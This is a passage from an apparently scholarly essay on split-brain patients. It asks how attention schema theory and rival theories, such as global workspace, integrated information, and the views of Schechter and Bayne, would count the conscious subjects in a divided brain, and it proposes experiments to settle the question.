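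A patient could pass by remembering the instruction, so the experimenter also has to make attention stray. A sudden flash at another position would do this on some trials. A hemisphere with a model of its attention should then tend to report the position that captured its attention, while a hemisphere without one should report the position it was told to watch or the place where it saw the flash. Some flashes would therefore have to be visible but too weak to capture attention, so that the hemisphere sometimes saw a flash without attending to it.

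Corballis describes an illusion that could provide the separate measure. When a line appears all at once, people see it spread from whichever end they are attending to. In split-brain patients, a cue high or low on one side of the visual field changed which way a line on the other side seemed to spread. Attention to one hemifield can therefore affect perception in the other, so each hemisphere may have more than its own attention to report.

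Cross-cueing would be harder with four positions on each side than with a choice between two, and response times would help expose it. De Haan and colleagues suggest a way to run a related test, of whether the hemispheres make independent choices, without using the hands. The patient would imagine one of several things, and a scanner would read the answer from each hemisphere at the same time. The same method might work for reports of attention.

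Instructing the right hemisphere would be difficult. TJ's left hand made only 4 of 12 gestures on spoken command but copied 9 of 9, so experimenters might have to teach the task by demonstration, and it is not obvious how to demonstrate "point to where your attention was". A failure would also be hard to interpret, since a hemisphere might use a model to control its attention without being able to report its contents. Success would be more informative, especially if the two hemispheres reported different positions at the same moment and both reports were correct.

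## One attention schema or two: testing the inference

Nobody has yet asked each hemisphere where its attention is, so for now we can judge the inference from divided attention to two subjects only by its reasoning. Graziano's overviews of the theory, *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014) and *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022), do not say how many subjects a split-brain patient is. The 2022 paper lists Gazzaniga's 1970 book *The Bisected Brain* among the forerunners of Graziano's approach but does not discuss split-brain patients. Anyone who wants a count has to reconstruct it from the theory's claims about control, models and reports, and Graziano might not accept the result.

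### Does each controller need its own schema?

The evidence for separate control is mixed. J.W. seemed to have a single focus of attention, while most of Arguin's patients could prepare for targets on both sides at once. If each hemisphere does control its own attention, then according to the inference each must have its own schema, because a controller needs a model of what it controls.

This claim has a weaker and a stronger form. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) predict that people can attend to something without being aware of it, but will control that attention less well. In 2022, Graziano wrote that without awareness of an item, control of attention to it "almost entirely breaks down". If a schema only improves control, a hemisphere without one could still direct its attention, though clumsily. But if control requires a schema, any hemisphere that controls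 its attention must have one or be able to use one.

The experiments behind the claim compare stimuli that people notice with stimuli that they don't. In McCormick's experiment, a cue on one side meant that the target would probably appear on the other. The cue drew attention automatically, so people had to shift their attention away from it. They managed this when they were aware of the cue, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed where the cue had been and they did worse. Graziano and Webb describe another experiment, in which people identified letters in the centre of a screen while moving dots appeared to the side. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too weak to notice. Graziano also cites studies in which people could not keep their attention on a relevant stimulus that they were unaware of.

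Surprisingly, a stimulus can affect people more when they don't notice it. Attention schema theory has a good explanation, which is that the schema has failed to register where attention has gone, so the controller cannot correct it. A simpler explanation, which needs no model of attention, is that a faint signal might be strong enough to attract attention but too weak to trigger whatever normally suppresses a distractor.

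Even if the theory's explanation is right, the people in these experiments presumably had a working schema that missed one stimulus, so the experiments did not test whether attention can be controlled without a schema. The closest thing to such a test comes from artificial networks, which according to Graziano could control a simple form of attention only when they had a schema.

Other results fit the strong claim less well. Graziano and Webb describe a patient with blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to things in part of the visual field while insisting that they see nothing there. Attending to particular places in the blind region improved the patient's performance on visual tasks there. Graziano and Webb present this as attention without awareness, but if the patient was choosing where to attend, it also looks like control without awareness. *A Cue from the Unconscious*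 reports that masked symbols, which are hard or impossible to see consciously, can make people anticipate a target in a particular place. Experimenters normally use visible symbols of this kind to get people to orient on purpose. A defender could reasonably reply that someone may be unaware of a symbol and still be aware of attending to the place it indicated. The weaker claim still seems safer.

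Graziano and Webb's own comparison of attention with the arm also allows for control without a model. A brain could learn to reach by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that worked. A model makes control more flexible, because the brain can use one description of the arm to plan many movements. A hemisphere with no attention schema might still have learned where attending is usually useful.

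Two controllers might also share one schema, as two dispatchers can send out taxis using the same map. After the operation, this would depend on how much information the schema needs from each side. To model the spatial attention measured in the cueing experiments, the schema might need little more than the location and strength of attention, and rough information about location does seem to cross the midline. But Graziano thinks a full description of attention would be extremely complex, because people also attend to sounds, thoughts, memories and feelings. The remaining pathways probably couldn't carry all that. The hemispheres might therefore share a model of spatial attention while each has its own model of attention to its thoughts, in which case a patient would have no single number of schemas.

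### A test that needs no introspection

If the strong claim is right, an experimenter could look for a schema in the right hemisphere without asking it to describe its attention. McCormick's experiment would need only a small change. A cue would flash high or low in the left hemifield, and the target would usually appear at the other height on the same side. The patient would respond with the left hand. If the right hemisphere could pull its attention away from the cue, it would be doing what people apparently can't do with a cue they are unaware of.

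The right hemisphere might succeed by using a shared schema, so success would not show that it had its own. The most informative result would be a patient who controlled attention well on the left but said aloud that there had been no cue. The schema helping to control attention would then not be the one available for speech. This result may be hard to get because many split-brain patients can report a flash anywhere in the visual field.

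Kingstone's patients could not use the right hemisphere to limit their search to the relevant items, which hints that it would do badly. Attention schema theory would predict this difficulty in a hemisphere without a schema, but Kingstone's explanation accounts for it equally well.

### Search that the display drives

Some attention needs no schema, even if the theory is correct. In his 2014 paper, Graziano guesses that nervous systems began to boost some signals at the expense of others about half a billion years ago. The hydra, a simple animal with a net of neurons, apparently cannot do this. A crab can, since neurons in its eye enhance the borders between light and dark. Sophisticated internal control of attention developed later, by about 350 million years ago, and the schema evolved to help with it. A crab with two eyes therefore has two places where signals compete, and presumably no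 schema in either.

The same could be true of visual search in split-brain patients. If Shipp is right, they have two competitions between signals but no obvious need for two schemas.

The patients knew which arrangement of colours to look for, so the display alone did not drive their search. But the target was the same on both sides, so one controller could have set the goal for the whole display in advance. A better test of separate control would give each side a different target, such as red above blue on the left and blue above red on the right. If patients could search for both targets as quickly as for one, and people with intact brains could not, that result would be hard to explain with a single controller.

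Graziano and Webb note that a stimulus that attracts attention speeds up processing very briefly and then slows it down for a short time. Half a second after Arguin's arrows appeared, a pure reflex might already have faded or reversed, which makes it a little more likely that the patients were controlling attention on both sides. This is only weak support, because arrows may work differently from flashes.

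### Where the schema might be

The location of the schema also matters, because the operation could divide it only if it depended on both hemispheres. Graziano (2022) links it to a network in the cortex, especially the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This region becomes active when people work out what someone else is attending to. The activity is often on both sides, but some tasks produce more on the left and others more on the right, and nobody knows why. Damage to the region on the right causes the most severe neglect, which affects both awareness and the control of attention.

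If the schema were only in the right hemisphere, cutting the corpus callosum would separate it from speech. Patients should then stop saying they are aware of things, or at least talk like people with severe neglect. D.D.C. behaved somewhat like that when he compared shaded bars, but split-brain patients generally keep talking about what they see and feel. Their left hemispheres must therefore have a schema or get information from one.

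This does not show that the right hemisphere has an attention schema too. Activity on both sides of an intact brain might come from two complete models or from two halves of one model, neither of which would work alone. Scans of intact brains can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

### Four designs

The evidence will be easier to compare with four possible designs for a split-brain patient's attention:

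- **Undivided:** one controller and one schema, with a single competition between signals.
- **Split selection:** a separate competition on each side, under one controller with one schema.
- **Shared schema:** two controllers that use the same schema.
- **Two schemas:** two controllers, each with its own schema.

Suppose a patient takes 50 milliseconds longer to respond for each added item when all the items are on one side, and responds 100 milliseconds faster after a cue pointing to the correct place than after a neutral cue. The patient searches displays with items on both sides, responds to targets after two arrows that point in opposite directions, learns a list of words in each hemisphere, and reports where attention is. The last row shows the actual data, which come from different patients.

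| Design | Search slope with items on both sides | Average time saved by opposite arrows | Effect of a longer list on the other side's memory | Reports of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | About 50 ms | None | Worse | One focus, whoever answers |
| Split selection | 25 to 50 ms | None | Worse | One focus, whoever answers |
| Shared schema | About 25 ms | About 100 ms | Worse only if the sides share a limit | Both foci, whoever answers |
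| Two schemas | About 25 ms | About 100 ms | Worse only if the sides share a limit | Each hemisphere reports its own focus |
| Data | 27.8 ms, against 49.2 on one side | Little for J.W.; as much as focused cues for most of Arguin's patients | Worse for J.W.; not significant for V.P. alone | Not tested |

A single controller gains nothing on average from arrows pointing in opposite directions, even if it always follows one of them, while two controllers can prepare for both sides at once. The search predictions assume that two controllers would each run their own scanner, and that less competition would help a single scanner by up to half.

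The undivided design does not explain the search results. Split selection explains the search slopes, J.W.'s response to the arrows and the shared limits on memory, but it has difficulty explaining the results from Arguin's patients, unless the arrows triggered reflexes or merely made each hand quicker to respond. The two designs with two controllers explain those results directly, but they require a separate explanation for J.W.'s response to the arrows, such as his left hemisphere usually winning the competition to direct his attention. They also require the controllers to share a limit on memory.

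It is hard to tell from performance whether a split-brain patient has one shared attention schema or two. In either case, two controllers direct attention, and where it goes may not depend on whether they share a schema or each have their own. Even perfect evidence of separate control would therefore not establish how many schemas there are.

Patients' reports about objects are an imperfect substitute for reports about attention. D.D.C. and D.D.V. could respond to stimuli on either side with either hand or in speech, which fits one schema or a shared one. Bekir's patients with complete cuts could not do this reliably, which fits two schemas better, but a patient might fail to name an object for other reasons. If the schema were shared but the details of a picture stayed in the right hemisphere, the left hemisphere should be able to report that it was aware of something on the left, but not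 what it was. De Haan and colleagues report roughly this for many patients. But a left hemisphere with its own schema would give the same report if it received only rough information about the object's location.

Tests of attention control might distinguish one schema from two if one controller has to respond to what the other is doing. Graziano and Webb argue that a schema lets the brain take attention to one thing into account when it adjusts attention to another. An experimenter could teach a patient to watch one place on each side, then use a flash to draw attention away from the watched place on the left. With a shared schema, the left hemisphere might compensate by attending less to the right and more to the left. With two schemas, it should carry on as before unless it had detected the flash itself. To check for that, the experimenter would need to include flashes that were visible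 but did not capture attention.

### Anterior callosotomy

Arguin's patients with anterior callosotomies are a difficult case for the inference, because most of them could divide their attention even though their hemispheres could still share visual information. If separate control requires separate schemas, and separate schemas make separate subjects, the operation turned each of these patients into two subjects. Each subject would see nearly everything the other saw, and neither the patient nor anyone else noticed the change.

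Someone committed to the inference could accept this, since two people watching the same film are still two people. But those two people differ in many other ways, whereas these two subjects might differ only in where their attention was during an experiment with arrows. It seems more sensible to conclude that one of the steps is wrong.

The inference is most likely to fail at the step from two controllers to two schemas. An anterior cut separates many of the frontal areas that help direct attention, but it probably spares the fibres between the two temporoparietal junctions, which lie further back. Patients with this cut might therefore have two controllers and one shared schema. This is only a guess, because Graziano's proposed network also includes frontal areas, and researchers do not know how much of it has to stay connected for the schema to be shared.

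MD, whose frontal areas were still connected, raises the opposite problem. One controller may have remained while much of the schema's network was divided. That would leave one controller with two schemas, a case the inference does not cover. If a schema exists to help with control, as the theory claims, then the theory needs to explain how control works in such a case.

Patients with anterior cuts would also be the easiest to ask about their attention, because they can usually talk about both sides. After showing opposite arrows, an experimenter could sometimes ask "Where are you attending?" instead of showing a target. If a patient said "both sides", and response times on other trials were consistent with this, one schema would seem to be describing a divided focus. If the patient said "the right" but responded just as quickly to targets on the left, attention to the left would be missing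 from the schema available to speech. People with intact brains should also say "both" when they track dots on both sides, and nobody takes this as evidence that they are two people.

### How many schemas, and how many subjects they describe

Even two schemas might describe only one subject. Graziano (2022) compares a model in the brain to a police sketch, which represents a real person even though that person isn't flat or made of graphite. Two artists can sketch the same suspect, so the number of sketches doesn't establish the number of suspects.

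Graziano attributes the "I" in "I am aware of X" to models other than the attention schema. To find out how many subjects a patient's brain describes, we would therefore have to look at its models of the self as well as its attention schemas. The little evidence there is, such as P.S.'s answer PAUL, suggests that the models of the self describe the same person.

Even when their hands conflict, patients do not describe themselves as two people. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman who was asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. Later she raised three fingers on her right hand and one on her left at the same time. When the examiner pointed this out, she said that her left hand often did things on its own. Her hands seemed to be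 giving answers from two sources, but she still spoke of herself as one person. Her remark probably came from her left hemisphere, though, and her right hemisphere might have described things differently.

The theory allows for a brain that describes two subjects. Graziano thinks people use attention schemas to understand others as well as themselves, because the brain can attribute awareness to any agent. A right hemisphere could in principle treat the speaking hemisphere as someone else, and represent that "she" had seen the word while "I" had seen the picture. Researchers could look for this by asking the right hemisphere to choose a picture of whoever had just spoken. If it chose the patient's picture, its model of the self would seem to include the speaker.

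The two parts of "I am aware of X" may need to be counted separately. The models behind "I" represent a body, a name and a past, and the hemispheres share all of these. The models behind "am aware of" represent attention, which may be separate on each side. A patient with two schemas would then have two descriptions of awareness, both attributed to the same person. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, argues that some human beings have more than one conscious mind, and her subtitle, *The Minds' I*, similarly pairs several minds with one "I".

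This does not quite settle the number of subjects, because the two descriptions can conflict. Suppose a circle appears on the left. The right hemisphere's models represent Paul as aware of a circle, and the left hemisphere's represent him as aware of nothing on that side. These could be incompatible descriptions of one man, or accurate descriptions of two subjects who both take themselves to be Paul. There is one subject if a model represents whoever fits the name, body and history it contains, but there may be two if it represents whatever system it tracks and helps to control. Graziano and Webb expect a creature with an attention schema to conclude that it is aware, but they don't say what "it" refers to when one creature has two schemas.

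### One subject, two, or no fixed number

The case for one subject relies on the content of the models, since both hemispheres seem to represent the same person as the one who is aware. J.W.'s single focus of attention and the hemispheres' shared memory limits also make it less clear that there are two schemas.

The best reply is that similar models do not have to belong to one subject. If a hundred robots each had a model that described it as Napoleon, there would still be a hundred robots, each separately mistaken. Someone who counts one subject in a split-brain patient therefore needs to explain how the hemispheres differ from the robots. The obvious answer, and a good one, is that the hemispheres' models describe and help control the same body. But this makes the count depend on the body as well as on the content of the models.

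The case for two schemas is stronger if many animals have one, as Graziano (2022) suspects of many mammals, birds and reptiles. If a lizard has an attention schema, it would be odd if a human right hemisphere, which can match pictures to words and remember them, had none. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A divided mind*, described P.S. as the first split-brain patient who clearly had "double conscious processes". They linked this to his unusual ability to use language in both hemispheres. Attention schema theory does not make awareness depend on language, so it gives less reason to treat him as an exception.

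But if each hemisphere can have its own schema after the operation, did it have one before? If it did, people with intact brains also have two schemas. Almost nobody counts them as two subjects, so the number of schemas can't be the number of subjects. If it did not, the surgery turned one schema into two by cutting connections, and anyone who defends the two-subject view has to say how many must be cut. BT's normal test results suggest that nearly all of them would have to be.

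That difficulty leads to the view that there is no fixed number of schemas. If a surgeon cut the fibres one at a time and the two sides of the schema gradually stopped matching, no single cut would seem likely to turn one schema into two. Different kinds of attention may also separate to different degrees, as Gazzaniga suggested in Scientific American about reflexive and voluntary orienting.

Attention schema theory fits this view better than many theories do, because it does not posit an inner essence that must be either one or two. Graziano and colleagues insist that there is a subject in the brain, though it is slightly mistaken about its own nature. Its belief that it is exactly one subject might be part of the mistake. Once researchers had established which controllers and schemas a patient has, how they are connected and what they represent, there might be no further fact about the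 number of subjects.

However, unclear cases do not rule out clear ones. There may be no definite answer to whether businesses that share most of their staff and accounts are one company or two, but two businesses that share nothing are plainly two companies. Attention schema theory would give good reason to count two subjects if a patient's hemispheres correctly reported different foci of attention at the same moment, neither could report the other's, and each treated the other as someone else. It would give good reason to count one if each hemisphere reported both foci as its own. Nobody has reports of either kind, so the lack of an agreed number may only reflect missing data.

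## How other theories count subjects in a split brain

Under attention schema theory, researchers can't firmly count the subjects in a split brain until someone asks each hemisphere about its attention. Under other theories, they would count something else, such as systems that broadcast information or sets of experiences that someone has together, and some existing evidence is relevant to those counts.

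As Schechter recounts, the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860, long before the operation existed, that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two. The British psychologist William McDougall was so sure his consciousness would stay whole that he offered to let the physiologist Charles Sherrington cut his corpus callosum if he ever had an incurable disease. Nobody took up the offer. Surgeons have since performed the operation on many patients without settling the question, largely because theorists disagree about what to count.

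### One workspace or two?

According to global workspace theory, specialised systems in the brain process most information unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a central "workspace" to many systems at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. The obvious rule is to count one subject per workspace. The theory is not very explicit about split-brain patients, but de Haan and colleagues infer that it implies two subjects, because the workspace lies mainly in the frontal lobes and each hemisphere has a prefrontal hub that could broadcast whatever that hemisphere processes.

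This fits a well-known version of the classic experiment, in which "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says "ring", the left hand picks out a key, and neither hand chooses a keyring. Each word seems to have reached one set of systems but not the other.

Some patients' abilities don't fit a neat division into two workspaces. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, notes that L.B. could name things on his left but not combine them with things on his right. Another patient, N.G., could combine things across the midline but not name those on her left. She could also match a pattern in her left hand with one she saw on the right, but not a pattern in her right hand with one she saw on the left, though both tasks require information to cross between the hemispheres. If surgery simply replaced one workspace with two, information that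 crossed for one purpose should have been available for others.

Workspace theory doesn't have to predict two subjects. An intact brain also has a prefrontal hub on each side, and workspace theorists count one workspace because the two hubs work together. They would need to say how much connection between the hubs is enough for one workspace, and the answer seems to depend on the information. After a complete callosotomy, the location of a flash can reach speech and both hands, while the identity of a picture often cannot. By the theory's standard, a patient might have one workspace for locations and two for pictures, which doesn't give a number of subjects.

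Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. De Haan and colleagues describe a study by Kutas and colleagues that measured the P3, a brain wave that may reflect conscious processing of a target. The P3 was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once than when one appeared alone, which suggests that the hemispheres share something at that stage. But in AC's dual-task recordings, the P3 to the second digit came with almost no delay, as we would expect if the hemispheres had separate workspaces.

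A better test would look for a separate workspace in the right hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues suggest adapting a method from Bekinschtein and colleagues, who played people groups of tones. A low tone after three high ones produced a P3 even when consciousness was reduced. After several such groups, a fourth high tone was unexpected because it broke the pattern across groups, and it produced a P3 only when consciousness was unimpaired. Researchers could show similar sequences of shapes in the left hemifield and see whether the right hemisphere detects a break in the pattern across groups, and whether the left hemisphere reacts as well.

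### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the system can report. The theory's measure, phi, is roughly how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. A system with more phi is more conscious. Almost any group of connected neurons has some phi, so the theory includes an exclusion rule to avoid counting millions of overlapping subjects in one brain. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

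Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an intact brain has a phi of 20 and each hemisphere alone has about 12. The whole brain has the higher phi, so there is one subject. The theory defines the phi of the whole by the division that would make the least difference, and after a complete callosotomy that division presumably runs between the hemispheres. The phi of the whole might then fall to 3, below that of each hemisphere, and each hemisphere would be a subject.

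A partial recovery would not be enough to restore one subject, because the whole must have a higher phi than either hemisphere. Suppose the left hemisphere has a phi of 12, the right has 11, and the remaining connections raise the whole to 11.5. The whole does not count as a subject because it overlaps with the left hemisphere, which has a higher phi. The right hemisphere does not overlap with the left, so it counts as a second subject, even though its phi is lower than that of the whole.

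De Haan and colleagues conclude that integrated information theory should count two subjects in a split-brain patient, because each hemisphere is much better integrated internally than with the other. Subcortical pathways make this less certain. They must raise the phi of the whole brain to some extent, and a structure densely connected to both hemispheres might integrate them more than the thin links suggest. Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, so the conclusion is a judgement based on wiring. It is still a sensible one, since two systems can exchange signals and remain two, as people do when they talk.

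The theory can account for BT, whose hemispheres stayed coordinated through a centimetre of splenium, since those fibres might be enough to keep the phi of the whole above that of either hemisphere. Its difficulty is that a second subject could appear without any change in BT's behaviour. If a surgeon cut the remaining fibres one at a time, the phi of the whole would at some point drop below that of a hemisphere, and a second subject would appear.

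De Haan and colleagues say that both workspace theory and integrated information theory could be in serious trouble if consciousness is unified in split-brain patients. This criticism applies better to integrated information theory, because workspace theory can count one workspace if enough information crosses between the hemispheres. But unified behaviour would not refute integrated information theory, because the theory does not use behaviour to count subjects, and two subjects could coordinate through the midbrain. The theory's count is firm mainly because patients' behaviour can provide so little evidence against it.

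### Recurrent processing and higher-order theories

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory links conscious perception to activity that loops back from later sensory areas to earlier ones. On this view, a person can be conscious of something without attending to it or being able to report it. De Haan, Lamme and colleagues say that even a normal mind contains "islands" of conscious information that are not integrated with one another. When people track dots on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere follows its own dots, yet one person seems to see them all. A split-brain patient might likewise be one subject whose islands are less integrated.

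They also cite experiments in which people see a brief array of letters and can report only some of them, although they seem to remember more. Bayne once defended a similar idea about split brains but now sees two problems with it. First, people in the letter experiments say they saw more than they could report, whereas split-brain patients don't. Second, a general limit on reporting can't explain why a patient says "ring" and not "key", since one word is no harder to say than the other.

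The theory also lacks a rule for counting subjects. If islands of experience can belong to one subject without being integrated, something else must explain why the islands in two people's heads do not. Participants in the tracking experiments have a corpus callosum to combine the results, so these experiments don't show that unity survives without it. The theory is equally compatible with a split brain having one subject or two.

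Higher-order theories say that a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents that perception. A representation of a circle is enough to see it unconsciously, but seeing it consciously also takes a representation that, roughly, one is seeing a circle. *Hemispheric disparity theory* groups these theories with others that require a second, higher-level representation, but gives no count of subjects for them. The natural way to derive one is to count the systems that represent their own perceptions, which would give two subjects if each hemisphere does this and one if only the left does.

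D.D.C.'s misplaced confidence fits higher-order theories, because he seemed to represent himself as having made a comparison that he had not made. The right hemisphere is harder for these theories to explain. P.S.'s right hemisphere could report a mood, which suggests that it represented some of its own states, but most evidence about other patients concerns what the right hemisphere knows about pictures and words. If it can match pictures without representing itself as seeing them, a higher-order theory would have to treat all that skill as unconscious.

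Higher-order theories are easy to confuse with attention schema theory because both require a hemisphere to represent something about itself to count as a subject. A higher-order theory requires it to represent its own mental states, while attention schema theory requires it to represent its own attention. If a right hemisphere could accurately judge how well it had seen a shape but could not tell where its attention was, that would count in favour of a second subject on a higher-order theory but not on attention schema theory.

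### No whole number

Philosophers have mostly started from the patients' behaviour rather than from a theory of the brain. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, Nagel (1971) suggested that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. The behaviour seems too divided for one mind and too coordinated for two, and the right hemisphere seems too capable to dismiss as an automaton. He thought the problem lay with the ordinary idea of "a single subject of experience and action".

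Thomas Nagel's claim that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds can be read in two ways. De Haan and colleagues take it to allow a fraction, such as one and a half first-person perspectives. *Split Brains*, a paper on Nagel and Derek Parfit, says both philosophers thought the question has no answer because the patient's minds cannot be counted. The second reading is easier to understand, because many things, such as clouds, have no definite number, while nobody has explained what half a perspective would be like.

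The mixed evidence fits Nagel's view very well, perhaps too well, because almost any combination of divided search, shared memory limits and unified speech would count as support. Results would count against his view only if the measures began to agree, for example if everything researchers could test in patients with complete cuts turned out to be divided. Bekir's patients may be closer to that pattern than the patients Nagel knew about.

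Speaks (2006) notes in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness* that if we explain what a person is in terms of minds, and the idea of a mind makes no clear sense, the idea of a person may not make clear sense either.

### Two minds in one person

Schechter avoids this by counting minds and persons separately. She argues that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds, each with its own experiences and intentions.

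Schechter's case for two minds depends on how mental states normally interact. In a summary of her book, she compares the experimenter to someone emailing a company's customer service department. If each reply shows an understanding of only the latest message, and never of how it relates to the others, the messages are probably going to different people. The left hand's answer "key" and the spoken answer "ring" are like those replies. A patient may eventually say "key" after watching the left hand point to a picture of a key and working out what the word must have been, which is how one person learns what another has seen.

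The best evidence for two minds comes from several cases in which the left hand tried to write on the back of the right hand, apparently to tell the left hemisphere what the right hemisphere had seen. The experimenter had to say "Don't write!" Writing there is a clever way of getting a message across, because the left hemisphere could feel it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Schechter's book, considers whether the writing might instead be a compulsive movement, like those some people with other brain damage make with one hand. He is convinced that there are probably two minds at least some of the time.

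The case for one person depends on self-consciousness. The left hemisphere talks as though it were the "only one home", as Schechter puts it, and neither hemisphere appears to recognise the other as someone else, which would be odd if there were two minds with normal self-awareness. Schechter argues from this that the two minds make up one person, because both think of themselves as the same embodied human being and neither can tell itself apart from the other.

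This explains the everyday unity of patients better than a plain two-subject view, but it has more trouble with emotion. A distressing picture shown on the left can upset a patient who says he saw nothing, as if both minds shared one mood. Schechter replies that the emotion could spread from one mind to the other, so that each has its own. That is possible, since moods also spread between people. But two people have separate bodies, each with its own heartbeat and hormones, while a patient's two minds would share one body.

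### Partial unity

The mood might belong to both sides. On the partial unity view, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Lockwood, two experiences can each share a subject with a third but not with each other. Suppose a bell rings while a patient sees a circle on the left and a square on the right. The patient experiences the bell together with the circle, and the bell together with the square, but not the circle together with the square.

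Most ways of counting subjects fail in such a case. We normally sort experiences into groups, one for each subject, so that all the experiences in a group are had together and none belongs to two groups. Here the bell is experienced together with each shape, but the shapes aren't experienced together. A two-mind theorist can restore the groups by saying there are two experiences of the bell, one for each mind, but on Lockwood's view there is only one.

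Bayne admits that the raw data fit partial unity better than two separate streams of consciousness, because patients like N.G. can combine information in many odd ways. He rejects partial unity mainly because he finds it inconceivable. He says we can't imagine being a bat but can make sense of the idea that there is something it is like to be one. He doubts we can make sense of a partly unified subject, since our own experience seems to show that if two experiences are each experienced together with a third, they are also experienced together with each other.

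This objection deserves less weight than Bayne gives it, because our own experience comes from brains with an intact corpus callosum and is poor evidence about what happens without one. The practical difficulty is more serious. A patient with one experience of the bell would behave the same way and give the same reports as a patient with two, so it is hard to see what could distinguish Lockwood's view from Schechter's.

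Theories of consciousness disagree about whether partial unity is possible. Integrated information theory seems to rule it out, because under its exclusion rule no part of the brain can belong to two conscious systems at once. Attention schema theory has no such rule. If the hemispheres shared a model of spatial attention but had separate models of attention to their thoughts, partial unity would be a fair description of the patient.

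### A stream that switches sides

Bayne proposes that a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. Whichever hemisphere is active supplies its contents. The patient may be conscious of "key" and conscious of "ring", but never of both at once, though quick switching makes it look that way.

The idea comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy, whose group showed patients pictures made from two different half-faces joined down the middle. The patients nearly always gave one answer. If the right hemisphere answered, nothing in the patient's words or expression suggested that the left disagreed, and vice versa. Levy first thought that each hemisphere had consciously seen its own half. Later she wondered why, in that case, neither ever objected to the other's answer.

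Other experiments support the same conclusion. Teng and Sperry tested six patients who could report letters or digits shown on either side alone, but missed many when both sides were shown together. Bayne adds that the operation does not divide the brain systems below the cortex, centred on the thalamus, that seem to keep people conscious, so they could support a single stream of consciousness in whichever hemisphere it moves to.

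Patients rarely mention sudden changes in what they see. Bayne suggests that patients may seldom switch outside the laboratory, and that the surgery may also prevent them from noticing when they do. He compares them to patients with neglect. When those patients imagined standing in a square in Milan with the cathedral behind them, they described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the cathedral, they named the buildings they had just left out, and the inconsistency did not trouble them.

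#### Switching and simultaneous search

Visual search looks like a direct test of switching, though Bayne cites the search experiments only in a footnote. If inspecting an item requires consciousness, and only one hemisphere is conscious at a time, one hemisphere would have to wait while the other searched. Spreading the items across both sides would then leave the patients' search slope about the same as when all the items were on one side, or raise it a little if switching took time. The slope was little more than half the one-sided figure.

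That counts against the simplest version of the switching view. But Bayne could reply that Shipp's single scanner could produce the same slope, or that both hemispheres could search unconsciously, with consciousness moving to whichever one finds the target. The second reply fits poorly with Bayne's suggestion that switches generally follow the patient's attention, since both hemispheres would be attending while only one was conscious. Anyone who thinks attention can operate without awareness, as Graziano does, could accept this.

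Arguin's results are harder for him to explain, because most of the patients could prepare for both sides at once. But readiness to respond need not be conscious.

Two recent papers also challenge the switching view. *A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) starts from the claim that patients can consciously identify two stimuli shown at the same time on opposite sides, although they can't say whether the two are the same. If both are conscious at once, the switching view is wrong. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, argues that the patient's perception of the word "key" must be conscious because the patient uses the word so sensibly. Finding a key by touch means understanding the word, working out how a key would feel, and rejecting other objects. He contrasts this with a thirsty patient with blindsight who could say where an object was but did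 not reach for it, although it was a glass of water.

Bayne could agree that "key" is conscious by the time the left hand searches for the key, because choosing with that hand may have shifted consciousness to the right hemisphere. Lövgren replies that two experiences in quick succession can still be disunified. That may be true, but his argument then depends on how close together the experiences have to be. He also concludes only that if the patient is one subject, that subject's experiences are not fully unified, which leaves open whether there are two subjects.

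A stricter experiment would show a different letter on each side, too briefly for consciousness to switch between them, and cover both immediately afterwards. Suppose a patient can identify each letter half the time. If the hemispheres see independently, the patient should get both right on about 25 per cent of trials. If only one hemisphere can be conscious at a time, and the other letter leaves no usable trace, the patient should almost never get both right except by guessing. If the result were near 25 per cent, Bayne would have to say that the second letter was stored unconsciously until consciousness switched to it. This reply is coherent, but it would make the switching view very hard to test.

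### One agent with split perception

Pinto, de Haan and Lamme count agents by asking what controls the patient's responses. In their view, the patient perceives the two sides separately, but one conscious agent has both perceptions and controls the whole body. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. The viewer has trouble combining them but is still one viewer.

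Their main evidence is that the way patients answer makes little difference, and they interpret Levy's half-face results the same way. Patients mostly went by the right half when they named the face and by the left half when they matched it to a picture, and de Haan and colleagues say that it didn't matter which hand did the matching. But in a passage that Bayne quotes, Levy's collaborator Colwyn Trevarthen recalled that changing hands could change which side the patient saw. If he was right, the responding hand sometimes mattered a good deal, as we would expect with two agents.

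Even perfectly unified control would not establish a single subject of experience, since two people can steer a canoe smoothly if they can both feel how it is moving. Defenders of the view also have to explain why the answers of Bekir's patients depended on which hand they used. Saying that these patients had less time to adapt suggests that patients regain unity after surgery rather than keep it throughout.

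*Hemispheric disparity theory*, published in 2026, accepts Pinto's description of unified consciousness but explains it with two systems. It proposes that each hemisphere has its own rough model of the whole body and the whole world, built partly below the cortex. The higher systems on each side work on the same reality from different angles, so their results overlap and rarely conflict. On this account, the patient's consciousness only appears unified. The paper offers no new experiment, but it illustrates how two theorists can agree about everything a patient does and still disagree about the number of subjects.

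### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what each view implies about the number of subjects in a patient with a complete callosotomy. The last column gives the result that would count most strongly against that view.

| View | What it counts | Verdict | Most damaging result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Systems that broadcast information | Two, or one if enough gets across | For two: detailed information from the left freely reaches speech |
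| Integrated information | Separate peaks of phi | Probably two | The whole brain has more phi than either hemisphere |
| Recurrent processing | No clear rule | Possibly one | The hemispheres make unrelated choices at the same time |
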